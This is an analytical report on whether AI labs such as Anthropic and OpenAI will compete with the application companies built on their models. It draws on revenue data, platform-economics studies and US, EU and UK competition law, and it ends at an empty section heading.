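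Nobody outside the labs knows exactly how their revenue divides between first-party products and model access. Anthropic divides its revenue by billing method. According to Sacra's profile of the company, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21% of the total. Subscribers mostly use Anthropic's own products. Usage fees come from companies like Harvey that build on its models, but also from companies whose programmers run Anthropic's Claude Code at API rates. First-party products therefore account for at least about 21% of revenue.

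Claude Code's revenue suggests roughly how much to add. In February it was $2.5 billion on an annualized basis, about 13% of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue, though some of that $2.5 billion came through subscriptions. Narayanan and Kapur judged that the API still dominated Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 but might not for much longer.

The split by billing method has hardly changed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts usage fees at $13.1 billion for the first half of the year. Subtracting that from the nine-month total gives the third-quarter figure.

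| Anthropic, 2026 | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | $13.1 billion (80%) | $13.2 billion (78%) |
| Subscriptions | $3.2 billion (20%) | $3.7 billion (22%) |

The shift to first-party products could be larger than these figures show. When a company drops Cursor and runs Claude Code at API rates, Anthropic collects usage fees both before and after the switch.

ChatGPT, rather than sales to businesses that build on OpenAI's models, has long brought in most of the company's revenue, which grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By October 2026 its annualized revenue was $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports suggested, according to Mills's (2026) *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

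OpenAI's revenue is shifting toward business customers faster than the company expected. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that consumers brought in about 60% of revenue at the start of the year and businesses 40%. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had expected the two to be equal at the end of 2026, but business revenue was ahead by August. In July, consumer revenue grew 20% from the month before and business revenue grew 32%. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that businesses brought in more than half of revenue, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

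That business revenue includes ChatGPT and Codex seats as well as API sales, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI earns from companies that build on its models. But OpenAI would still have a billion ChatGPT users if it lost every API customer, and Anthropic has no comparable user base. If the labs withheld their best models, the loss of API revenue that Big Technology warned of would therefore fall mainly on Anthropic.

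### How concentrated are the customers?

Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, as McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. That is about $550 million each. Anthropic didn't name them, but *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) reports that some investors had guessed they were Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot.

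Cursor is a weaker candidate than it seems. Judging by its growth, it probably took in $500 million to $650 million in 2025. A $550 million bill from Anthropic would have equaled nearly all of that revenue or exceeded it. That is possible, since Cursor was spending investors' money on tokens, but it would have left little for OpenAI's models, which Cursor also sold.

By 2026 no customer brought in more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and the five largest together brought in about 25% over nine months. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, so if the same five led throughout, it must have been about 29% in the first half. The rest of the revenue is spread widely. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September.

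Many of those customers are probably ordinary companies that use Claude for their own work. A hospital or a carmaker has no reason to leave because Anthropic launches legal software, and might buy it. The revenue at risk comes from a smaller group that includes some very large accounts. At the third-quarter rate, the top five customers pay $14.2 billion a year, an average of $2.8 billion each. In the earlier trading example, keeping a model private stopped paying off once the lab lost $3.2 billion a year from its other business, so losing two customers of that size would more than cancel the gain.

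Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of the $69.8 billion Anthropic owed for computing over the following twelve months. The company has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to fixed minimum spending over several years.

For now, the chip shortage limits how much a lab loses when a customer leaves. If Spellbook moves its spending to OpenAI, Anthropic can sell the same computing power to someone else. Once the new datacentres open, Anthropic may not find another buyer, and it will still owe most of the cost of the chips. A lab will then have more to lose by annoying its customers than it had in 2026.

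### Partners that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own cloud customers and sell AI products that compete with it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments to the three at $269 billion or more, including at least $121.3 billion for Google's hosting.

Anthropic has not reduced its reliance on cloud partners for sales. They handled 47% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. At the third-quarter rate, sales through these partners come to about $32.5 billion a year, so the $269 billion equals more than eight years of those sales.

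Each partner could do without Claude more easily than Anthropic could do without the partner. Google sells Gemini on the same cloud platform as Claude, and Amazon has its own model, Ergo. Microsoft sells Copilot, and in October Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that Microsoft wanted its staff to rely less on Anthropic. SpaceX, another large supplier of Anthropic's computing power, owns Cursor.

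But the cloud companies would also lose by harming Anthropic, because Amazon and Google own stakes in it. In one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake than from its advertising business. These stakes probably carry few votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally can't vote. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust elects most of the board. Amazon can't outvote Anthropic's management on product launches, but it can charge more for chips or put another model first in its catalogue.

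A cloud company earns money from computing whether a law firm uses Harvey or Claude for Legal, so it has little reason to protect Harvey. It would object much more if Anthropic stopped supplying its best model for resale, because its customers might move to a cloud that had one as good. Dependence on the clouds therefore mainly discourages labs from keeping their best models to themselves. It does little to stop them from launching rival products, except in office software, where Microsoft and Google have their own products to defend.

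The clouds' cut also gives Anthropic a reason to sell directly. If gross margins are 72% on Anthropic's own computers and 30% through the clouds, as assumed earlier, moving $1 billion of sales from a cloud marketplace to a direct contract would add $420 million of gross profit. Offering its own product is one of the easiest ways for Anthropic to win a direct contract.

Business software companies can be similar partners. Tunguz reports that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made Claude the default model in its AI agents and in Slack, its messaging product. Salesforce also owns a stake in Anthropic that Sacra values at about $5 billion. If Anthropic launched its own system for sales teams, it could lose its default position in software that companies use every day.

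### Why customers want a promise

A company that builds on a lab's model has to spend money before it knows whether the lab will copy its product. Suppose a start-up could spend $10 million on software that checks insurance claims. The software would bring in $16 million if the lab didn't copy it and $4 million if it did. Building the software makes sense only if the start-up thinks the chance of being copied is below 50%.

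Suppose the lab would earn $6 million on the tokens that the start-up's software uses, or $9 million by selling a copy. Before the start-up has built anything, the lab gains by promising not to sell a copy, because it wants the start-up to go ahead. Once the software exists and insurers like it, the lab would earn $3 million more by breaking the promise. The founder can foresee this, so a promise that nobody can enforce may not persuade her. If she doesn't build the software, the lab earns nothing from it, unless its own staff would have had the same idea.

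Reputation can partly replace a contract. The lab gains $3 million by copying one product, but loses $6 million for each similar start-up it scares away. This restraint is weaker when every lab competes with its customers, because a founder who avoids Anthropic may face the same risk at OpenAI.

Narayanan and Kapur find that companies have been wary of letting labs train on their documents, their private tests or the records of what AI agents did inside their systems. But they point out that a lab needs only one willing customer in each sector to get started. If one large insurer sold its claims records to a lab, other insurers would be much less protected by refusing to sell theirs.

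### What have the labs promised?

On the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026) quoted the company as saying it might compete with such startups in "select categories". The wording doesn't rule out any category. By then Anthropic had entered coding, law, finance and design, and was developing drugs.

Altman's statements are warmer, but they concern the concentration of power. In the July interview in which he said he wanted everyone to have the strongest AI, he added, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." In February he had told an Indian news agency that leaving AI power to one company or country would be "disastrously bad", according to PTI's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. OpenAI's written principles also promise to resist consolidating power "in the hands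 of the few", as Tech2's *AI should not concentrate power in a few hands* reports. OpenAI could act consistently with all of these statements and still launch a competitor to each of its customers' products, so they are evidence against the reserved-model outcome but hardly any against the rival-product outcome.

Either company's terms let it cut off customers that compete with it, as Brookings noted, though a supply contract can give some protection while it lasts. OpenAI used a change-of-ownership clause to leave its contract with Cursor, which suggests that leaving would otherwise have been harder. But The State of AI points out that Cursor's customers had never seen that clause, so they couldn't have known that their choice of models depended on who owned Cursor.

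Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people might include application companies, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike that balance. Anthropic could also argue that competing with its customers serves the mission by funding safety research.

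OpenAI has made a more useful commitment through its products. In September 2026 it released a version of GPT-6 Astra configured for legal work and let Harvey and Legora, another legal AI company, build on it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026). Law firms can use the same configuration in ChatGPT, so Harvey can use a legal model as good as the one it competes against. OpenAI could withdraw the offer, but Harvey would notice at once and could send more of its work to Claude. Some people have proposed that regulators require this kind of equal treatment.

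### How application companies protect themselves

A business can protect itself most easily by using several labs' models. Spellbook's *Get Claude for Law* presents the company's access to Claude, GPT-5 and other models as a selling point, and Spellbook used that flexibility when Anthropic entered its market. Cursor had similar protection when OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models, which handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Tunguz.

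Customers' ability to switch models limits what a lab can charge. If a company pays $10 million a year for tokens and would need $1 million to adapt its instructions and tests to another lab's model, its current lab can't raise prices by much more than 10% before switching would save the company money within a year. Switching doesn't stop the lab from selling a competing product, though. Spellbook now pays OpenAI, but Anthropic still sells Claude for Legal.

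Some companies go further and train their own models. Harvey has trained open-weight models on data from the use of its product, as have Cursor, for coding, and Intercom and Decagon, which sell AI agents for customer service. Customer service suits this method well because the company can see how each conversation ended. If a customer returns the next day with the same complaint, the answer probably failed. A lab that only supplied the model sees the answer but not whether it worked. The company can train its model to prefer answers that settled the problem, and the model improves as more people use the product.

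This defence costs too much for small companies. If keeping such a model current costs $5 million a year in staff and computing, and the model cuts the token bill by 80%, a company with a $20 million annual bill saves a net $11 million. A company with a $1 million bill loses $4.2 million, and the break-even bill is $6.25 million.

It also depends on others continuing to release good open-weight models. Tunguz notes that the Chinese lab Z.ai released a smaller version of its GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence but put conditions on the flagship. A company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before hosting the flagship for others. Few application companies are that large, but many rent open models from hosts that are. But the chipmaker Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open models, partly because it doesn't want a few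 labs and cloud companies to control who can use AI.

The third protection is to hold something the lab can't reach. Narayanan and Kapur observe that most of the data that would tie a customer to a lab is in systems run by companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP. A lab can get around this if its agents do the work that spans those systems, because customers may then care less about where the records are. But if the agents connect through open standards, customers can replace the agents too.

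Workflow has turned out to be a weaker barrier than data. Sacra argued that lasting spending on legal AI goes to tools that work inside Word, with the firm's playbooks, tracked changes, approvals and links to other systems. Claude has since gained several of these features, including tracked changes in Word. In *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI*, written for Spellbook in November, Pajkovic (2026) acknowledges that Claude also costs a fraction of the price of an enterprise legal product. But Pajkovic says Claude lacks market benchmark data, meaning information on which contract terms other companies accept. Spellbook has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Anthropic can copy an editing feature in months, but it would have to buy or collect thousands of signed contracts to match the data.

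### What happened on other platforms?

Economists and management researchers have studied several companies, usually called platform owners, that entered markets their partners already served. Intel is the classic case. For *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (2007), Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson interviewed Intel staff about how the company decided when to make products that work with its processors. Intel wanted other firms to make as many of these products as possible, because they improved computers and so helped sell processors, and because it didn't believe it had the skills to make them all itself. Those firms reasonably feared that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested.

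Intel responded partly by giving one group the job of raising demand for processors. That group shared designs for connecting devices, such as the USB port, without charging royalties, while other units had to make money from products such as motherboards. Outsiders could deal with the group that had no products to sell them. An AI lab could separate its units in a similar way, and Anthropic has already published an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, for connecting AI models to other software.

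The comparison with Intel has limits. Intel dominated PC processors, so nearly any good new program or device helped it. Anthropic has less reason to nurture a good new legal product, which might run on Claude this month and GPT-6 the next. Labs may also be more confident in their skills than Intel was, since AI agents now write most of their code. And the study covers only Intel, a successful company, so it explains how its managers thought but doesn't measure whether their promises changed what outsiders built.

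In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu followed more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling about 3% of them itself. It chose popular, well-reviewed products and tended to avoid those that took more work from the seller. After Amazon entered, demand for the products rose and customers paid less for shipping, but the affected sellers did less to expand on the site.

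Labs also seem to choose successful markets, such as coding and law. The low entry rate understates the risk to application companies because a lab enters a whole category at a time. A lab that entered only three categories out of a hundred would still compete for a large part of all spending on AI if one of them was coding.

Amazon also had more to gain by entering than some labs do. It typically collects a commission of around 15% from an independent seller, so replacing the seller lets it compete for the other 85%. Cursor spent nearly all its revenue on models and computing, much of it with the labs. Suppose a coding product and a legal product each take in $100, and the coding product pays a lab $90 for tokens while the legal product pays $20. Replacing them would add at most $10 to the lab's revenue from the coding customer and $80 from the legal one. But much of that $80 pays for sales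 staff, support and licensed data, which take the kinds of effort that kept Amazon away from some products.

Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, studied apps on Android, Google's phone software. They compared apps that Google seemed likely to compete with to apps that it didn't threaten. Developers of the threatened apps updated them less often and raised their prices before Google had launched anything. After Google entered, they reduced updates and raised prices further. They also shifted their effort to new apps and to apps that Google didn't threaten.

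If application companies respond as the Android developers did, a lab can weaken their products just by hinting that it might compete with them, and it would lose token sales even if it never launched anything. So far the best-known companies have done the opposite. Harvey raised more money, and Cursor put its leaders on a war footing. Both had investors willing to fund competition with a lab, which most Android developers lacked. Cursor's steep price rises resemble the Android result, but the cost of its tokens explains them better.

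A second Android study found an effect in the opposite direction. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Jens Foerderer, Thomas Kude and colleagues, 2018) examined 6,620 apps around the 2015 launch of Google Photos. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update, compared with similar apps in other categories. The study attributes the increase to Google's launch getting more people interested in photography apps, which most benefited larger and more diversified developers.

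The two results may differ because of the markets involved. Many of the apps in Wen and Zhu's study already had much the same features, so they offered little that a free version from Google lacked. Spellbook received more requests for demonstrations after Anthropic released its first legal plugin, which looks more like the photography case. Most lawyers were new to AI contract review, and Anthropic's publicity reached people whom Spellbook's had not. That benefit should shrink as more law firms choose an AI contract reviewer, because another launch by Anthropic is then more likely to make them reconsider their supplier than to introduce them to the idea.

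## Could competition law or regulators stop a lab?

A company that builds on a lab's model can also turn to the law if the lab starts to compete with it, but the law would have to work quickly. In 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice before ending its access to some Claude models, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University for regulating model suppliers.

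The main US competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade and from monopolising a market or trying to. The second ban is the one that applies to a lab acting alone. In the EU, Article 102 of the main treaty forbids a company from abusing a dominant position. A company without that kind of power can mostly treat its customers as it likes, so anyone bringing a case against a lab must first show that the lab is powerful enough.

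### Is any lab powerful enough?

Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model access at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. US courts rarely find a monopoly below half of a market, and usually look for two thirds or more. European courts presume dominance above 50% and have occasionally found it at around 40%, so Anthropic would be a borderline case there. OpenAI had half the market two years earlier, and a court would probably take that as a sign that no lab's lead is secure.

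Someone suing Anthropic could argue that Claude is a market of its own. Courts test this partly by asking whether a seller could profitably raise its price by 5% or 10%. At a 70% gross margin, a 10% rise lifts Anthropic's profit on $100 of tokens from $70 to $80, so the rise is profitable if Anthropic keeps more than 87.5% of its sales. Spellbook's move to OpenAI suggests that many customers would leave, but SemiAnalysis found that much cheaper models barely affected what customers would pay for Opus. A lab's claims to investors about its pricing power could also be used as evidence against it.

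The three labs dominate the market together, but US law doesn't treat companies as a joint monopoly just because they behave alike. EU law recognises collective dominance, but only where companies act almost as a single company. The price war of 2026 is good evidence that the labs don't.

Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each lab dominates for a few months after a release and uses that time to gain a lasting advantage elsewhere. This may well describe how a lab would harm its customers, but it would be hard to prove in court because the lab's lead would probably have ended before the trial.

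### Refusing to supply a rival

In the US, even a monopolist may usually choose its customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The rival's share of skiing in Aspen fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the rival.

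The Court narrowed the exception in *Trinko* (2004). Telecoms law required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors, and a competitor's customer complained that Verizon filled competitors' orders late. The Court ruled that this didn't break antitrust law and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of what the Sherman Act covers. The Court reasoned that forced sharing discourages companies from investing, turns judges into price-setters and may help competitors collude.

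Windsurf's case resembles *Aspen* in that Anthropic had been selling to it willingly. But lower courts now generally expect proof that the company gave up profit for no sensible reason except to hurt a competitor. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. If chips were short, it could have sold Windsurf's share to someone else without giving up profit. OpenAI has an even better defence for cutting off Cursor, because it cited both the breaches by Musk's companies and its own need to account for how customers use Astra.

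Brookings concluded in March 2026 that US antitrust law offers little hope of stopping a lab and that only a new law would change that. It also doubted that cutting off access would work while customers can switch models. Switching limits the harm, but it also makes the lab's market power harder to prove. A start-up with five days to rebuild its product can lose many customers even if the market as a whole is competitive.

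European law is more favourable to the customer. Under *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company generally had to supply a competitor only if the competitor couldn't do business without it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this rule for platforms built for outsiders to use. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding car chargers work with Android Auto, its software for cars. The court held that such a refusal could be an abuse even if the app could survive without access, though a company may refuse where access would threaten security. Labs build their APIs for outsiders, so the relaxed rule would fit them well if any lab were dominant.

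Other European rules help less. Constantin points out that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who want to leave a provider, but not customers the provider drops.

### Supplying a weaker model or favouring its own product

A lab could keep a competitor as a customer but give it an older model, slower answers or lower usage limits. This is hard to challenge in the US because in *Trinko* the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon gave its competitors poor service. If the lab has no duty to supply a customer at all, it generally has no duty to supply its best model.

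In Europe the closest precedent is *Google Shopping*. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for displaying its own shopping service prominently in search results while pushing competing services down the page. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. A dominant lab that gave its own legal product a better model than it sold to Harvey might face a similar case.

Customers would also have to notice the difference. Windsurf knew at once that it had lost access, but a company whose requests take slightly longer may blame its own software. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation which found that a cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve its partner, a large AI lab. The FTC learned this by using its legal power to demand documents, a power start-ups don't have.

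### Squeezing a rival on price

In the earlier coding example, a lab and its rival sell the same $200 plan, but the rival pays far more for tokens. US and European competition law differ on whether this is legal.

US courts compare the lab's prices with its own costs. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a price-squeeze claim from internet providers that bought wholesale access from AT&T and competed with it for customers. It held that a company with no duty to deal with its rivals at wholesale can legally squeeze them as long as its retail price isn't predatory. The lab in the example covers its token costs even with the heaviest user, so the plan is legal. The lab would lose money only if that developer used more than about $5,800 of tokens a month. Even then, the rival would have to show that the lab could later raise prices enough to recover its losses, which is unlikely while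 other labs sell similar tools.

EU courts ask whether the lab's product would make money if the lab paid the same price for tokens as its rivals. By that test, the lab's plan would do no better than its rival's, which lost $3,900 a month on the heaviest user. The Court of Justice held in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that such a margin squeeze can be an abuse even if the company had no duty to supply its rivals. So the same $200 plan could be legal in the US but illegal in the EU if the lab is dominant.

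### Copying a customer's product

Competition law generally allows a company to copy a rival's idea, since customers gain from the extra choice. It is less clear whether a lab may use what it learns as a supplier. In the US this depends mostly on the contract and trade-secret law, although the FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise about how it uses data. In the EU, Amazon settled a case in 2022 by promising not to use independent sellers' private data in its own retail business.

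A lab that promises not to train on customers' documents still has other useful information. Anthropic can tell from a coding or legal company's bills how quickly that company is growing. Ramzanali and Rajan would ban a lab from using an app's private business information to compete with that app, which probably covers bills. But the lab could say, perhaps truthfully, that it entered coding because everyone knew coding was popular.

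### Buying a competitor

Authorities have the best chance of acting in time when a lab buys a company, because large deals can't close without their approval or at least a waiting period. But authorities may not object. SpaceX, for example, completed its purchase of Cursor within two months of exercising its option.

A lab can also hire a company's staff without buying the company. Google, for example, paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology. Ramzanali and Rajan say such deals are designed to avoid review. But in 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection counted as a merger it could review, although it then cleared the deal.

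### The EU's Digital Markets Act

Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission does not have to prove dominance and harm in each case. The Commission names a large platform as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service, and the company has six months to comply with a list of duties. Among other things, it may not rank its own products above its rivals', use business customers' private data to compete with them, or force users of one listed service to sign up for another.

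By April 2026 the European Commission had named seven gatekeepers for 23 services under the Digital Markets Act, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). They include Google's parent, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of the 23 services is a model API. ICLE, a US law and economics research centre, notes that the Act doesn't cover new AI companies, whatever their size, if their products fit none of its categories.

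Many of the companies and groups the Commission consulted wanted the Act to cover AI fully, but in April the Commission decided not to amend it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe this as a decision not to extend the Act to generative AI. That is right for now, but in its *DMA Review* the Commission also promises to assess whether some AI services are "virtual assistants", a category already in the Act. That category would suit ChatGPT better than an API. Applying it might stop OpenAI from favouring its own services inside ChatGPT, but it wouldn't clearly help Harvey, which pays to use another company's model.

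The Act therefore restricts Google more than its two main competitors. The Commission already applies it to AI features inside Google's search and Android, and in January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Android must work with other companies' AI services. It was still investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for cloud computing. Cloud companies handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, and designation could affect how Amazon and Microsoft resell Claude, but the duties would fall on them and not on Anthropic.

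### The UK's powers

Under a British law in force since January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then write rules for that company, such as a ban on favouring its own products. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google for search, and to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search decision covers Google's AI summaries but not its Gemini assistant.

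A company can be given strategic market status only if its turnover is above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Anthropic took in about $33 billion (roughly £25 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, so it is probably large enough or soon will be. The CMA must also judge whether the company's market power is "substantial and entrenched", looking at least five years ahead. That test is harder because it is difficult to predict which lab will lead even five months from now.

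### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

No court or competition authority is publicly known to have ruled on a lab's treatment of an application company. The largest antitrust case against the labs instead concerns an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Four subscribers filed it in California on September 18, 2026, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They rely on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had proposed that labs coordinate and had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had answered that the labs needn't wait for one.

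The case still matters to application companies because it concerns an agreement, and someone challenging an agreement doesn't have to show that any party to it is a monopolist. Labs that agreed to keep their best models from coding companies would face much more legal risk than one lab that did so alone. Citing safety might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that their ban on competitive bidding was meant to protect the public.

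The closest bill in Congress would open up the market for AI agents that shop or manage money for people (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026), but it isn't aimed at how labs supply application companies. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. An older bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have banned large platforms from favouring their own products, but it never reached a vote of the full Senate or House.

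### Should labs have to treat customers equally?

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass a rule modelled on the one that has applied to US telephone companies since 1934. A lab could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed, usage limits or access to new versions. It could sell tiers at different prices, but could not give companies it owns or invests in priority for scarce computing capacity, or charge customers a fee for using several labs' models. It would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service. Congress could impose the rule by law, the FTC could try to impose it under its existing powers, courts could order it after a lawsuit, or labs could adopt it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a law because a lawsuit would bind only one lab at a time.

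Supporters argue that labs have too many reasons to favour some customers over others. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, for example, so OpenAI could gain by treating Harvey better than other legal software companies. Under the rule, Windsurf would have kept its access to Claude. Brookings prefers the rule to a ban on labs selling products, because customers benefit from those products.

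One objection is the cost of compliance, because the draft covers anyone who offers a foundation model, so a ten-person lab would have the same duties as Google. A size threshold would fix that. Disputes over which customers are similar would be harder to fix. A lab could argue that Claude Code isn't like Cursor because it isn't a separate customer that the lab bills, and the draft doesn't settle whether a lab's own product counts as a customer.

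Opponents would also repeat the point from *Trinko* that companies invest less if they have to share the results. In the earlier software example, equal treatment would cost a skilled lab about 3% of its income, which seems too little to stop it from training the next model. In the trading example, though, keeping the model earned far more than selling it. But a lab that offers a model to no customers hardly discriminates between them, so an equal-treatment rule would probably not apply to the trading desk. The rule might even encourage labs to keep models private, as in Farrell and Weiser's platform example.

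The most serious objection to the draft is that it could conflict with safety. It lets labs block hostile states and criminals, respond to security incidents and obey the law. That covers orders like the one the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026, which The National CIO Review (2026) called the first use of export-control law on a commercial AI model at scale. It's less clear whether a lab could limit a powerful model to a few trusted companies when the others have done nothing wrong. If it couldn't, an excluded company could sue, and the lab might release the model too soon or not at all. But a broad exception would let a lab cite safety whenever it wanted to keep a model from a competitor. Lawmakers could require labs to publish the conditions for access, let an outside body hear appeals, and apply the same conditions to the labs' own product teams. That would slow some releases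 but make false safety claims much harder to maintain.

### What could anyone stop in time?

| Case | Began | First order or decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's shopping service (EU) | November 2010 | June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
| Google's search monopoly (US) | October 2020 | Court ordered remedies in September 2025 | Almost 5 years |
| Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months |
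| Google's special status in search (UK) | January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months |
| Meta's ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp (Italy) | November 2025 | December 2025 | About 1 month |

Several generations of models would come out before an ordinary antitrust case ended. By comparison, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice before cutting it off, and the labs' leads last a few months.

Italy acted quickly by issuing a temporary order while it continued investigating. The WhatsApp case is the closest parallel to a lab cutting off an application company, because Meta was shutting competitors of its own assistant out of a platform they already used. The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and was still sending Meta charges in April 2026, so even temporary measures can take months. Temporary measures also require evidence of dominance, which Meta has in messaging but no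 lab clearly has in models.

US judges can also order a company to keep supplying a customer until trial. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ, a start-up that analysed public LinkedIn profiles for employers, to stop collecting them. Within three months hiQ won a court order restoring its access, without having to prove that LinkedIn had a monopoly. LinkedIn won the case five years later, by which time hiQ had almost shut down. An application company would find it harder to get such an order, because it uses a lab's private service under a contract that the lab can usually end.

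Authorities could probably block a purchase in time, and in Europe they might stop a sudden cut-off if they could show dominance. They are unlikely to catch a price squeeze or a weaker model before it harms businesses, and copying may not be illegal. Rules that applied in advance would be faster. Narayanan and Kapur argue that governments should set standards now for moving data and agents between suppliers, before customers are locked in.

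For now, a contract protects an application company better than competition law does. OpenAI said it had given Cursor the longest notice their agreement allowed, which is why Cursor had 76 days and Windsurf had five. A company with enough bargaining power could ask for a year's notice of termination, access to new models on the day the lab's own products get them, and a term that stops the lab from cancelling if the company is sold. Harvey might get some of these terms, but a start-up paying by credit card won't.

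## What evidence would show which outcome is arriving?

Contract terms would also be useful evidence. If labs widely grant the kind of terms Harvey might win, such as access to new models on the same day as the labs' own products, application companies have less reason to fear that labs will keep the best models for themselves.

The rival-product outcome has already arrived in coding and law, so the open question is whether it lasts. One to three years, up to the end of 2029, is long enough for several generations of models and a few rounds of contract renewals, but too short for any lab to get a new drug approved.

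### What each outcome would look like by 2029

If the supplier outcome were returning, labs would close some of their own products or stop improving them, and subscriptions would shrink as a share of revenue. So far that share has risen. Anthropic earned $789 million from subscriptions and about $3.8 billion from usage fees in 2025, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), and the subscription share rose from 17% that year to 22% by the third quarter of 2026. The labs' hiring doesn't suggest a retreat either. In May, Willison (2026) classed 229 of OpenAI's 703 job openings and 105 of Anthropic's 390 as enterprise sales and support in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*.

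If the rival-product outcome lasts, labs will enter more markets, and the companies already there will keep getting new models at about the same time as the labs' own products. Companies that spend most of their revenue on tokens will struggle, and companies like Harvey will do better. Labs dropping products or holding models back from competitors would count against this outcome.

The reserved-model outcome would be established if, over several releases, Claude Code or ChatGPT ran for six months or more on a stronger model than API customers could buy for ordinary work such as spreadsheets. One late release wouldn't be enough. Cloud companies handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, up from 11% in 2023, according to 龙玥 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. That share should fall if the best models never reach the clouds' catalogues. Same-day access for competitors would be evidence against this outcome.

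Signs of the operator outcome would appear in public registers. US rules generally require any company that holds more than $100 million of listed shares at the end of a month to publish a quarterly list of them, even if it invests only its own money. A lab that traded shares on a large scale would probably have to file. But the first list isn't due until February of the next year, and it leaves out short positions, futures, cryptocurrencies and anything the lab bought and sold within the month. Alphabet already files a list because of its other investments, so a trading desk at DeepMind would be harder to spot.

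Drug trials are easier to follow, though a lab's first trial might not appear in a register. US regulators keep applications to start trials confidential, and the legal duty to register begins with phase 2. A listed company would probably announce a phase 1 trial anyway. If no lab has filed, registered or announced anything by the end of 2029, that would be fairly strong evidence against the operator outcome in finance, but weaker evidence in drugs, where Anthropic doesn't expect trials before the end of 2028.

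### The latest readings

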